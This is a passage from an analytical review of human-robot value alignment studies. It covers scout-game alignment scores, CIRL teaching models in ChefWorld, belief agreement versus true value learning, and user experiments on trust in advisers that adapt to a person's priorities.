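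The proposal-only group shows why these meanings need separating. Its scouts averaged a tau of 0.2, far below a perfect score. Ties in the assigned values can lower the highest possible score, but not nearly enough to make 0.2 a success. According to the article, all groups had at least 60 per cent of the ranking right by the 25 per cent mark. If that figure was converted from tau, these scouts had already reached about 0.2 by then and would have received some 35 more answers without improving on average.

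The scouts may have stopped improving because their weights were already good enough to produce acceptable routes, which left few surprising answers to learn from. Players without explanations may also have kept giving answers that didn't fit their values, which would have pushed the scouts' weights back and forth. The share of routes that players accepted late in the game would help to separate these explanations. If players accepted nearly all of them, the scouts had probably run out of informative answers, but if players kept refusing, the scouts were still getting surprising answers and not benefiting from them.

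Individual scores can also change while the average stays steady. If one team's tau rises from 0 to 0.67 while another's falls from 0.67 to 0, their average stays at 0.33. Tau itself can stay the same while the weights change. This might explain an apparent contradiction in the article, which says at one point that the scouts' values had not converged in the first half of the game. The order of the weights may have settled by 25 per cent while the weights themselves were still changing, but Yuan and colleagues don't say so.

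### Removing people by their scores

The way Yuan and colleagues handled the data also raises three problems, which come from analyzing their methods rather than from a published critique.

The researchers removed the 13 outliers based on their alignment scores: 4 from the proposal-only group, 2 from the brief-explanation group and 7 from the full-explanation group, which left 45 people in each. They don't say in the article whether the equal group sizes were a coincidence. They also don't say whether they looked for outliers within each group or across all of them, or whether they applied the rule to the scouts' scores, the players' scores or both.

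If the rule was applied within each group, it could have made explanations look more helpful than they were. Suppose the middle half of one group's scores runs from 0.33 to 0.67. The rule would remove any score below about −0.17. If the middle half of a more varied group runs from −0.33 to 0.67, the lower limit would be −1.83, and no tau can be that low. The rule would therefore remove failures from the more consistent group but keep them in the other.

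If everyone removed had ended with a tau of −0.33, putting them back would change the scouts' averages from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 to roughly 0.16, 0.37 and 0.39. The groups given explanations would still score higher, but the apparent difference between brief and full explanations would nearly vanish. Even if the four people removed from the proposal-only group had all ended with a perfect score, its average would rise only to about 0.27. The players' results are more vulnerable to the removals, because the differences between full and brief explanations were only just significant, and removing extreme scores tends to make small differences look more significant.

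### Games of different lengths

Yuan and colleagues measured progress as a percentage of each player's own game. Games lasted about 16 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of between 3 and 4, so games of 12 and 20 rounds would both have been common. The 25 per cent mark falls after nine answers in a 12-round game and after 15 in a 20-round game. The averages at that mark therefore combine teams that had exchanged different amounts of information.

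The length of a game probably also depends on the values the scouts are learning. The game ends when they reach the far corner, so it will tend to be short if the commander values speed and long if the commander wants every circuit investigated. Scouts that wrongly conclude that speed matters most may finish early and reach each percentage mark after fewer answers. A designer would want to know how many answers the scouts needed to learn a set of values, but a curve plotted against percentages can't show this.

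This problem mainly weakens the claims about how quickly the estimates converged. It can't explain the difference between the groups, because a quarter of the average game was 3.9 rounds in the proposal-only group and 4.1 in each of the others, a difference of less than one answer.

### Reading the answer off the screen

Players may have entered the percentages on their own panels when asked what the scouts believed. That could have been reasonable, since they knew the scouts were trying to learn from their answers. A player who did so would score well once the scouts had learned her values, even if she had ignored their proposals.

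The comparison between brief and full explanations is evidence that players did more than copy their scouts. If they had only copied, the two groups of players should have been about equally accurate, because their scouts were. Instead, players who got full explanations were significantly more accurate from the halfway point on.

Two other results count against it. The scouts in the proposal-only group improved during the game, so players who copied their own percentages should have improved too, but their scores hardly changed. Copying from the start would also have made the players' scores level off when the scouts' did, at 25 per cent, rather than at 50 or 75 per cent.

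These replies don't rule out a weaker version of the problem. Players may have gradually come to assume the scouts had learned their values, and a panel of detailed reasons may have persuaded them sooner. The full-explanation group would then score higher because more of its members were copying. The small difference between the scouts' average scores, 0.4 and 0.5, would also carry over to the players if many of them copied.

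### What the public data could settle

The researchers' Dryad deposit, *Dataset from: In-situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), contains an 80-megabyte data archive and a short file guide. If the archive includes every slider answer and the scouts' weights at the time, a reanalysis could test for copying directly by examining the rounds in which the scouts were wrong. With several answers from each of 135 people, a statistical model could estimate how closely players followed each set of weights and whether full explanations made them follow the scouts' weights more closely.

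Other researchers could also rerun the comparisons with all 148 people, if the archive includes the outliers. They could plot the scores against the number of answers instead of the percentage of the game. To test convergence, they would need to follow individual games and measure how far the scouts' weights moved between rounds and how far those weights still were from the true values. They could then count how many teams had settled, how many had come close to the true values, and how many had settled elsewhere.

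A reanalysis would still use the same players and the same game, so it couldn't replace a replication. A brief search found no published replication or critique of the experiment, but it may have missed some. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites the results as evidence that the person and the robot were learning each other's values. This is a more modest claim than convergence, and the data support it better, at least for the groups that saw explanations.

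## When both sides agree about the robot's belief and the belief is wrong

A player in the scout game could set all four sliders correctly while her scouts still misjudged her values. Simulations from 2026 suggest that a person and a robot can settle into this state. The simulated pair came to agree about what the robot believed, but the robot hadn't necessarily learned the person's true values.

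### A belief about a belief

Unlike the scouts, some robots assign a probability to each thing the person might want. These probabilities are the robot's belief, *b*ᴿ. The person has a belief about the robot's belief, *b*ᴴ(*b*ᴿ), and either belief can be right while the other is wrong.

Suppose a cook wants soup, and her robot helper is trying to work out whether she wants soup or salad:

| Robot's probability for soup | Cook's estimate of it | Likely result |
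|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | The robot is wrong, and she knows it needs correcting |
| 10% | 95% | The robot is wrong, and she sees no need to correct it |
| 95% | 95% | The robot is right, and she can get on with cooking |
| 95% | 10% | The robot is right, and she wastes effort correcting it |

In the first row, belief agreement is perfect, although the robot is 90 per cent sure of the wrong dish. The cook is in a good position to correct the robot, but she still needs an action that will change its belief. If both dishes need toast, slicing bread won't help.

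Beliefs of this kind can be nested without end. To predict what the cook will do, the robot may need a belief about her estimate, and she may need a belief about the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the players can coordinate perfectly before the game starts. Yuan and colleagues stop at a commander who knows how a level-1 scout learns, because they think people can manage this much reasoning.

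### Teaching a robot to make soup

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* takes another approach to CIRL, a formal game in which the human and robot share a reward that only the human knows. It looks for a way for the human to teach and a way for the robot to interpret that teaching, chosen to fit each other so that neither player has to reason any further.

The researchers tried this on a simulated cooking task called ChefWorld. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toast. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. They receive a reward only if they finish the dish the person has in mind, which she can't tell the robot. On each turn she sees the robot's action before she chooses her own. The probability that she chooses action *a*ᴴ is:

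*P*(*a*ᴴ | *θ*) ∝ exp(*β* *Q*(*s*, *b*ᴿ, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*))

Here *θ* is the recipe she wants, *s* is the state of the food, and *Q* is the best result the team can expect after these two actions. The rationality coefficient *β* sets how reliably she picks the action with the highest *Q*. Since *Q* depends on what the robot believes, an action can be valuable because it informs the robot, even if it does nothing to the food.

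The robot uses the same rule in reverse. After each of her actions, it multiplies its probability for each recipe by the probability of that action under that recipe, then rescales the results to sum to 1:

new *b*ᴿ(*θ*) ∝ *P*(*a*ᴴ | *θ*) × *b*ᴿ(*θ*)

The two formulas depend on each other because the value of her action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on how valuable the action would be to her. The researchers solve the game backwards from the last turn, and at each turn look for a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

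In the researchers' example, the person wants soup but the robot initially expects salad. On the second turn she waits, although someone who wanted salad and was trying to teach the robot would have added spinach. With invented numbers, a pragmatic robot might start at 80 per cent for salad and calculate a 90 per cent chance that she would wait if she wanted soup and a 10 per cent chance if she wanted salad. Its probability for soup then rises from 20 to 69 per cent. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe. Someone who wanted salad could then wait too, presumably leaving the spinach to the robot, so it learns little from her waiting. In the original example, the person takes the same actions with both robots, but only the pragmatic one makes the soup.

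They also calculated how often a team would cook the right dish out of four, starting with equal probabilities:

| Person's rationality coefficient | Literal reading | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| *β* = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| *β* = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| *β* = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gain is large unless the person's choices are very noisy. But the person also behaves differently in the two columns, because in the first she ignores what the robot is learning. The comparison therefore can't separate the gain due to her teaching from the gain due to the robot's interpretation of it.

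The solution also assumes that the person knows the robot's belief. The researchers acknowledge that she can't observe it, but suppose that she can calculate it or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her errors as random noise in her choices. Random noise is a poor model of someone who is consistently wrong, because it would make her mistakes vary. The commander who thought her scouts cared only about speed would keep correcting the same imaginary fault.

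The players also need to use the same convention. In the researchers' example, a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours is the obvious convention, but swapping them would work just as well if both players expected it. If each followed a different convention, the robot would fetch the wrong object every time. People often settle on the obvious option, but the mathematics doesn't determine which option is obvious.

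### When the person has to estimate the belief

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, drop the assumption that the person knows what the robot believes. Their simulated person has to work it out from the robot's actions, using a particle filter. The filter keeps 100 guesses, called particles. Each particle is a complete belief the robot might hold, such as 40 per cent soup and 60 per cent salad. (In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, by contrast, each particle is a reward function that a person might attribute to the robot.)

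Each particle represents a possible robot belief. At each step, the filter updates every particle as the robot would update that belief after the last pair of actions, then checks which particles fit the robot's next action. Suppose the probability of soup is 10, 40, 60 and 90 per cent in four particles, and the robot fetches spinach, which it would do only if it thought salad more likely. The filter discards the last two and copies the others to keep the number of particles constant. The modelled robot always takes the action it rates highest, so fetching spinach doesn't show whether its probability for soup is 10 or 40 per cent. The person can tell those beliefs apart only if they later lead to different actions.

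The robot can't see the person's estimate of its belief, so Li and colleagues have it use the belief itself. They justify this by saying the two will be equal once the process has converged. Before then, the robot interprets the person's actions as if she already knew what it believed. The method removes this assumption from the simulated person but not from the robot.

The article's final formula for updating the person's estimate multiplies every recipe's probability by the same number, which would leave the estimate unchanged after rescaling. The simulations presumably used the particles differently, perhaps by averaging them, but the article doesn't explain how.

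### Two tasks and three rival methods

Li and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In their version of ChefWorld, the person and the robot each choose an ingredient at every step and receive a reward of 1 if the ingredients match the person's dish. In GridWorld, the person and the robot move around a square grid with several marked points. Each point is worth 1 or −1 depending on the person's preferences, and the reward elsewhere depends on the distances to those points.

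Two of the rival methods come from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), which made CIRL games much faster to solve. Earlier solvers had to check every rule the person might follow for choosing an action based on the recipe she wants. With four actions and ten recipes, there are over a million such rules. Malik and colleagues noticed that once the robot has a plan for responding to each action, the solver can directly calculate the person's best action for each recipe. This works because the person in their game has full information and doesn't have to guess how the robot will respond.

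Li and colleagues used one version of this method that assumes a perfectly rational person and another that allows for noisy choices. The third comparison method, oDec-AIRL, learns the person's behaviour without an explicit model of how she chooses. The researchers repeated every experiment ten times and averaged the results.

In ChefWorld, the particle-filter robot ended up assigning the highest probability to the person's true preference, followed by the version that allows for noisy choices, then oDec-AIRL, then the version that assumes perfect rationality. The particle-filter robot also collected the most reward in the larger kitchens (eight recipes with five ingredients, and ten recipes with six). In GridWorld, the robots' estimates fluctuated much more, but the particle-filter robot again came closest to the true preferences.

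These results don't show clearly how much the particle filter helped. If the robot's method had a value function that took the robot into account, the simulated person used it to choose her actions. Otherwise she used her own value function, which ignored the robot. Some robots may therefore have had a more helpful partner than others. The article also reports no significance tests, and ten runs aren't many for methods whose estimates fluctuate.

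### Agreement without the right values

The more interesting experiment varied *β*, the reliability of the person's choices, over 500 steps in ChefWorld. The robot began with equal probabilities for all the preferences, while the person began with a random estimate of the robot's belief, so that they wouldn't agree from the start. Li and colleagues then tracked the distance between the robot's belief and the person's estimate of it:

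| Rationality coefficient | Belief agreement settles at about |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | never |
| 1 | step 260 |
| 5 | step 140 |
| 10 | step 80 |

With *β* at 0.5, the person's actions were so random that the robot learned little from them. Its belief kept changing, so its actions gave her no steady evidence of what it believed. At the three higher values of *β*, the two sides reached belief agreement, and they did so sooner when her choices were more reliable.

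However, the robot gave her true preference a lower probability with *β* at 10 than at 5, even though Li and colleagues report closer belief agreement at 10. (Elsewhere they say that all three settings settled at a comparable level of agreement, so the difference in speed is clearer than the difference in closeness.) They conclude that belief agreement isn't sufficient for value alignment.

Li and colleagues also state what else the robot needs. For every wrong candidate *θ*, the person's actions have to keep adding evidence in favour of her true preference *θ*\*:

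Σ log [*P*(*a*ᴴ | *θ*\*) / *P*(*a*ᴴ | *θ*)] → ∞

The sum runs over all her actions. An action that is twice as likely under the true preference as under the wrong one doubles the odds in favour of the true preference, and ten such actions multiply those odds by 1,024. An action that is equally likely under both adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose the possible dishes are soup, stew and salad, and the cook wants soup. She keeps choosing ingredients that soup and stew share. The robot soon rules out salad but stays at 50 per cent each for soup and stew. The cook can work this out from its behaviour, so the two sides agree about the robot's belief. They could go on for hundreds of steps without the robot learning which dish she wants. Her knowledge of its belief helps only if the kitchen has an ingredient that separates soup from stew and she uses that knowledge to choose it.

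A robot can be right about someone's preferences without that person knowing it. The information-seeking robot in the study by Habibian and colleagues usually learned what it needed, but people never felt confident enough to stop teaching it. Belief agreement is therefore not a necessary condition for value alignment in robots in general, although Li and colleagues call it one.

### Why a more reliable person might teach less

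Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people are worse at choosing actions that teach, so the robot learns less from them. This seems inconsistent with their own choice rule, in which the person's *Q* includes the future benefit of a better-informed robot. A higher *β* should therefore make her choose useful teaching actions more reliably. In the 2017 calculations, the human-robot team's success rate rose steadily with *β* and reached 100 per cent with a perfectly rational person.

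A more likely explanation is that very reliable choices hide how strongly someone prefers one option to another. For example, one candidate set of values might make an action better than its alternative by 0.6 points, while another makes the same action better by only 0.2. If the true difference is 0.6, the robot can identify it only from how often the person picks the better action:

| *β* | Picks the better action if the difference is 0.6 | If it is 0.2 | Choices needed for odds of about 20 to 1 |
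|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 52% | 608 |
| 1 | 65% | 55% | 158 |
| 5 | 95% | 73% | 18 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 88% | 26 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 98% | 166 |

The last column uses the average evidence from each choice. At low *β*, the person chooses almost at random under either candidate, so the robot learns little. At high *β*, it also learns little, because she nearly always picks the same action under both. With these invented numbers, the robot learns more from each choice at a *β* of 5 than at 10, but the order depends on the case. If the true difference were 0.2, it would learn more at 10, because an occasional pick of the worse action would be strong evidence against the larger difference.

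In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied how rational a robot expected its teacher to be. The robot lost the least reward at intermediate settings. It learned nothing from the demonstration if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected near-perfect behaviour, it couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same path.

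Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied the question more broadly in *Human irrationality*. In one example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, so her mistake reveals her preference. The researchers simulated several kinds of irrationality in 20 small decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. For all but one kind, at least one setting gave a robot with enough data more information than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a model of how people weigh gains and losses.

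These robots had an exact model of how the simulated person was irrational. When Chan and colleagues instead had a robot treat a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its estimate could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour altogether.

Even if Li and colleagues are right that *β* should stay within a certain range, their numbers don't transfer to other tasks. The choice rule multiplies *β* by *Q*, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling *β*. A *β* of 5 in their kitchen game may describe a very different degree of reliability than it would in another game.

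### A simulated person and a real one

Li and colleagues used a simulated person in these experiments instead of human participants. The simulated person chooses her actions by the same kind of rule that the robot uses to interpret them, so the robot's model of her is largely correct by construction. The results show what can happen if people behave like the model, but not whether people estimate a robot's belief in this way or how often they would reach agreement with a robot that was wrong.

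In the study by Milli and Dragan, the pragmatic robot inferred the rules better than the literal one with simulated teachers, but not with real ones. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers still use simulations because they can't choose how a real participant will be irrational, and they usually have no independent way of knowing what she wants. The scout experiment solved the second problem by assigning values to the players.

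The simulations also ran far longer than people played. Participants in the scout game gave about 48 answers over 16 rounds, while beliefs in ChefWorld took 80 steps to agree in the fastest case and 260 when *β* was 1, Li and colleagues' standard setting. A step isn't equivalent to a round, but 260 rounds of the scout game would take nearly six hours at the pace of players who saw brief explanations.

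People might need much less time than the simulation suggests, because a robot can tell them what it believes, whereas the simulated person had to infer this from the robot's actions. But real people may understand a robot's belief and still be unable to correct it. In the scout game, players understood the scouts better with full explanations than with brief ones, but the scouts did not learn significantly more.

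## When people bring their own values

In the scout game, the panel on the commander's screen shows the right answer. In experiments by Bhat and colleagues, there was no right answer, and each participant decided how much to risk a soldier's health to save time. The robot had its own weights for health and time. When it started with no information about people's priorities, participants trusted it more if it learned and adopted their priorities. When it started with a good guess about people in general, learning each person's priorities had no measurable benefit.

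### A choice between health and time

The participant plays a soldier who searches 40 sites in a town for gunmen. A drone scans each site and reports the chance of a threat. A robot adviser then recommends either going straight in or sending an armoured robot for protection, and the participant decides. The armoured robot takes about 15 seconds to deploy, so using it everywhere would take 10 of the 25 minutes allowed. A soldier who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health, and 23 of the sites have gunmen.

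The person and the adviser each have a reward function with its own weights for lost health and lost time. The researchers told participants to limit the damage to the soldier and to finish quickly, but let them decide how to balance the two goals. Bhat and colleagues say the task therefore has no "true" reward function. Participants report their priorities on a slider before each mission, but the rules don't make those priorities the correct ones for the team.

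### What a choice reveals

After each choice, the robot uses Bayesian IRL to update its probabilities for how much weight the person puts on health, and the rest of the weight goes to time. It assumes that people follow its advice either because they trust it or because they would have chosen the same action anyway.

Consider a hypothetical case using costs from the researchers' simulation, in which deploying the armoured robot costs 10 units of time and meeting a threat without it costs 10 units of health. The drone reports a 90 per cent chance of a threat, and the adviser recommends going in without the robot. The adviser treats two values of the person's health weight, 0.5 and 0.8, as equally likely. At 0.5, going in has an expected cost of 4.5 and sending the robot costs 5, so she should slightly prefer to go in. At 0.8, the costs are 7.2 and 2. With a rationality coefficient of 1, a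 person deciding for herself would send the robot 38 per cent of the time at the lower weight and over 99 per cent of the time at the higher one. If she rejects the advice and sends the robot, the probability of the higher weight rises from 50 to 72 per cent.

If she follows the advice, how much the robot learns about her priorities depends on how much she trusts it. At a trust level of 0.6, the probability of the lower weight rises to 59 per cent, but at 0.9 only to 52 per cent. Someone who trusted the robot completely would follow any advice, so the robot would learn nothing about her priorities. A rejection is equally informative at any level of trust below that, because the robot assumes that anyone who ignores its advice is choosing for herself.

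### Simulated teams

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* first paired the robot with simulated people, varying both sides' weights and setting the average chance of a threat at 30 or 70 per cent. Trust fell most when a cautious person worked with a risk-taking robot, or the other way round, and the loss was greater in the more dangerous town. In the safer town, a robot with the wrong weights could still keep a person's trust.

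The researchers then compared an adaptive robot with one that always gave health and time equal weight. The fixed robot never has a reason to recommend protection, because using the armoured robot always takes 10 units of time and going without it loses at most 10 units of health. That suited simulated people with a health weight below 0.5, who trusted both robots about equally. People with higher weights lost trust in the fixed robot but not in the adaptive one.

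Trust could also be low when the weights matched. If the robot and the simulated person were both extremely cautious, the person often grew to distrust the robot, because it chose its advice by the expected results and she judged it by the actual ones. For someone who puts nearly all the weight on health, sending the armoured robot makes sense when there is a 20 per cent chance of a threat. But four times out of five the robot finds no threat, and the advice seems to have wasted time.

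The simulated people followed the robot's model of them, as in Li and colleagues' simulations, so only the user study shows whether real people behave that way.

### Three robots and real participants

The researchers gave real participants three versions of the adviser. The non-learner assumes that the person shares its weights. The non-adaptive learner infers the person's weights and uses them to predict their choices and trust, but bases its advice on its own weights. The adaptive learner replaces its own weights with those it infers. Each participant completed one mission with each version, in varying orders, without knowing which version they had.

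Bhat and colleagues tested 12 engineering students in the 2023 study. On a questionnaire after the mission, the students reported significantly more trust in the adaptive learner than in the non-learner (*p* = 0.001) or the non-adaptive learner (*p* = 0.014). The trust ratings they gave after every site were, on average, significantly higher for the adaptive learner than for the non-learner (*p* = 0.044), but not significantly higher than for the non-adaptive learner. They also followed the adaptive learner's advice more often than that of the other two. The paper's conclusion also mentions improved performance, but the paper gives no performance results.

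A larger test with 24 students is the second experiment in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*:

| Average over 24 participants | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 sites | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
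| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The three versions differed significantly on everything except performance. The user study in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* has the same number of participants and identical results, so it is evidently the same experiment. The 12 students from 2023 may also be among the 24, since the researchers wrote then that they were collecting more data. The three publications are therefore not three separate confirmations.

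The non-adaptive learner inferred participants' weights by the same method as the adaptive learner but didn't use them to change its recommendations. People trusted it hardly more than the robot that learned nothing. Learning people's priorities seems to have made little difference to their trust unless it changed the robot's advice.

The higher rate of agreement is less surprising. An adviser that has learned what someone tends to choose will recommend those choices, so the person will follow its advice more often even if it never changes their mind. The researchers think this is roughly what happened. Participants could usually decide for themselves from the threat level and search times they saw, and they behaved much the same way with all three advisers. Agreeing with the adaptive adviser may then have made the work feel easier and the robot seem more trustworthy.

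That would also explain the results for performance. Participants felt they had performed better with the adaptive learner than with either of the others, and they were less frustrated, but the measured score didn't differ significantly. The researchers describe performance as unchanged, but with 24 people and a wide spread of scores, the experiment can't rule out a real gain of several points. The University of Michigan's press release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), errs the other way by stating that team performance improved, when only participants' own impression of it reliably did.

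### Starting with a good guess

The robots in that experiment began with a uniform prior, treating every health weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In the paper's other experiment, with 30 students, the robot started from a typical distribution of weights, which leaned towards protecting the soldier. The researchers built this distribution by running the learning algorithm on data from an earlier study and combining the results.

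With this informed prior, the differences almost disappeared. Average trust was 0.73 for the non-learner, 0.71 for the non-adaptive learner and 0.72 for the adaptive learner. Participants followed the advice at 35 or 36 of the 40 sites whichever version they had, and neither workload nor performance differed significantly. The fixed weights were presumably close enough to most people's own that the adaptive learner had little to correct.

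The only significant difference was that participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner in future than on the non-learner (3.70 against 4.34 on the seven-point scale, *p* = 0.012). The researchers suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it seem less predictable. The difference may also be due to chance, since they tested seven measures.

The benefit in the 24-person experiment therefore depended on what the adaptive learner was compared with. The other strategies used weights based on the uniform prior, whose average is 0.5. If the costs resembled those in the simulation, which the paper doesn't say, robots using these strategies would often have advised people who mostly cared about health to go in unprotected. The non-learner with typical weights earned at least as much trust (0.73) as the adaptive learner that started with no information about users (0.65).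 The comparison is rough because these were different groups of students, but it suggests that a designer with good data on the users could get most of the benefit from a sensible default set of weights.

Such a default works only if people want similar things. The participants were all students at one university, and most people would probably put a soldier's health ahead of speed. The researchers expect learning each person's values to matter more with a more varied population, or with two goals that divide people more evenly.

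This may also be part of the reason explanations made no difference to trust in the scout game. All the scouts tried to serve the player's values, so no group worked with robots pursuing something else.

### Misjudging someone's appetite for risk

A robot that learns about a person can learn the wrong thing. Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang tested what happens when it does, in a paper for *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind and AI. Their robots model a person's attitude to risk with cumulative prospect theory, which comes from behavioural economics and describes how people's choices depart from expected value when gains and losses are uncertain. For example, many people prefer a certain $100 to an 80 per cent chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average.

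Some earlier evidence suggested that such a model helps when it is right. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues found in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) that the model predicted people's choices better than the usual assumption of rational but noisy behaviour, and that robots using it worked with people more safely and efficiently.

Smith and Zhang trained one robot to play with risk-averse partners and another to play with risk-seeking ones, then paired each robot with both kinds of people. This two-by-two design varies the person's attitude to risk and whether the robot's model of that person is correct. The analysis covers 38 participants, who each played seven games in which they and the robot pursued a target together at some risk of a penalty.

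Teams whose robot had the wrong model earned significantly less reward and completed significantly fewer tasks, both in simulation and with real people. Their games also lasted longer. Participants rated the mistaken robot as less trustworthy on average, and their trust in it declined over time. The teams also took more risks than cautious people preferred and fewer than bold people preferred. The short paper gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how large these differences were.

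The researchers tried to induce attitudes to risk instead of relying on participants' own, so that they would know what the robot should infer. They told some people to expect a high chance of a large penalty and others a low chance of a small one, and excluded eight people who didn't behave as intended. Someone who expects a large penalty will play cautiously even if she has no particular dislike of risk, so when the robot was wrong, it may have misjudged her beliefs about the game rather than her values.

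People lost trust in both Bhat and colleagues' fixed advisers and these mistaken robots, but performance clearly fell only with the mistaken robots. One likely reason is that Bhat's participants made every decision themselves and could ignore bad advice, while a player in a joint pursuit needs her partner to move well. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, have since built an agent that adapts to a partner whose attitude to risk is unknown. It coordinated better than an agent that assumed a rational partner, though so far only in simulation.

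Trust may also be harder to repair after a conflict over values than after a mistake. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), people ran into a hazard and their partner then explained why. Some partners had failed to detect the hazard, and others had knowingly chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Partners who admitted an error regained trust in every respect. Those who said they had put speed first regained people's confidence in their ability, but not in their goodwill or integrity. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

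### Checking an estimate when nobody knows the answer

Even a known right answer can depend heavily on the researchers' choices. In the robot experiment in *CRED* (2026), participants compared pairs of robot routes after hearing, for instance, that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy there. The researchers translated the instructions into exact weights, with a penalty of 2 for distance on grass and 0.1 for distance on paving, and scored the robot against those. The instruction doesn't imply that particular ratio, but fixing the weights lets the researchers calculate how far the robot fell short.

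When participants aren't assigned values, researchers can only compare the robot's estimate with what people do or say they want. Bhat and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence, recording 40 choices per mission and asking for a slider rating beforehand, but they don't report how close the robot's final estimate came to the rating. They conclude from participants' agreement and trust that the adaptive learner learned their values. The informed prior came from the robot's own inferences about earlier participants, and the main evidence that it was accurate is that new participants agreed with the robot's advice.

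Agreement between a person's choices and the robot's advice is weak evidence that the robot has estimated the person's health weight correctly. At many sites the drone reports a chance of a threat near 10 or 90 per cent. With the simulation's penalties, anyone with a health weight between about 0.53 and 0.91 would go straight in at the 10 per cent sites and send the armoured robot to the 90 per cent sites. A robot could therefore estimate the weight at 0.6 when it is 0.85 and still give the right advice nearly every time. The error doesn't matter much if the robot only gives advice in that town, but it could matter a lot if the researchers used the estimate elsewhere.

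Choices can also have causes other than values. Someone who enters a dangerous site unprotected may care about speed, but she may also distrust the drone or be bored by the 30th site. The robot's model has a term for trust and a term for random error, and it attributes whatever those terms don't explain to her weights.

Self-reports can also conflict with behaviour, as studies of driving show. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that people wanted a self-driving car to be considerably more defensive than they were. They preferred the style they believed to be their own, but they drove more aggressively than that. A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), likewise found that only some people preferred a car that drove as they did, while most chose a passive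 style that adjusted to traffic. A robot that learned accurately from these people's driving would still have given them a ride they didn't want. Asking them to describe their driving would not have resolved the conflict either, because people are often wrong about it.

In Bhat and colleagues' study, errors in self-report also affect the performance score, because the researchers used the participant's slider setting to weight the team's remaining health and time. A team that finishes with 60 per cent of its health and 40 per cent of its time scores 54 if the participant put 70 per cent of the weight on health, and 46 if she put 30 per cent there. A participant who misjudged her own priorities would get the wrong score even if the mission went exactly as she wanted.

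A robot might even change the answers that researchers want to check it against. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people which of two words better described a set of images representing a human value. They had picked images that fitted both words about equally well. Two robot heads then answered, and when both disagreed with a participant, participants changed their minds about a quarter of the time. Bhat and colleagues' participants set their slider again before each mission, after working with up to two other advisers. Comparing the three settings would show whether their stated priorities had changed, but the papers don't report this.

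McKinlay and colleagues conclude from their review that researchers don't yet understand well how to assess alignment while people and machines are still influencing each other. A partial check for the search mission would be to have each participant complete some sites without advice and see how well the robot's estimate predicted their choices there. This would remove the influence of trust, but not of boredom or doubts about the drone.

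### What participants thought the robot valued

Bhat and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the robot and would rely on it, but never what weights they thought it was using. Trust ratings don't measure this, because a person can distrust a robot either because she thinks it is reckless or because she thinks it can't detect gunmen. The experiments therefore test only the robot's inference about the person and the effects of acting on it.

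Smith and Zhang's experiment has the same gap. In their simulations, they inspected the simulated person's model of the robot and found that a mistaken robot's actions surprised her more. With real participants, they had only a survey about trustworthiness. Pusceddu and colleagues came closer. They used two robots, one that linked its descriptions of pictures to human experience and one that commented on things like colour, and asked participants which seemed more aware of human values. Participants could tell the robots apart and considered the first more loyal, though their choices showed no clear preference for it. But both robots followed a script, so neither had an estimate of the participants' values for them to read.

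A two-way version of the search mission would need to ask participants both what the robot has learned about their priorities and which priorities it is pursuing. One question was enough in the scout game because the scouts act on whatever they believe the commander wants. The non-adaptive learner, however, may believe that a participant puts 80 per cent of the weight on health but base its own advice on a weight of 50 per cent. The participant could be right about one of these and wrong about the other. If she thinks the robot has misunderstood her, she may keep rejecting its advice to correct the robot, although more information about her priorities won't make it adopt them.

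### Whether the robot should match the person

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* argues that matching someone's values completely may not always be best, because copying an extremely cautious person could reduce both the team's performance and trust. It suggests a compromise between the person's and the robot's weights but doesn't test one.

The performance score couldn't show that a participant's values were bad for the mission, because it uses those values as its standard. If she cares only about health and searches the town very slowly, the lost time won't lower her score. To find out whether matching her values is best for the team, researchers would need a standard that doesn't come from her, such as the priorities of whoever ordered the search. But a robot that departed from her values to meet that standard would be serving someone else's values.

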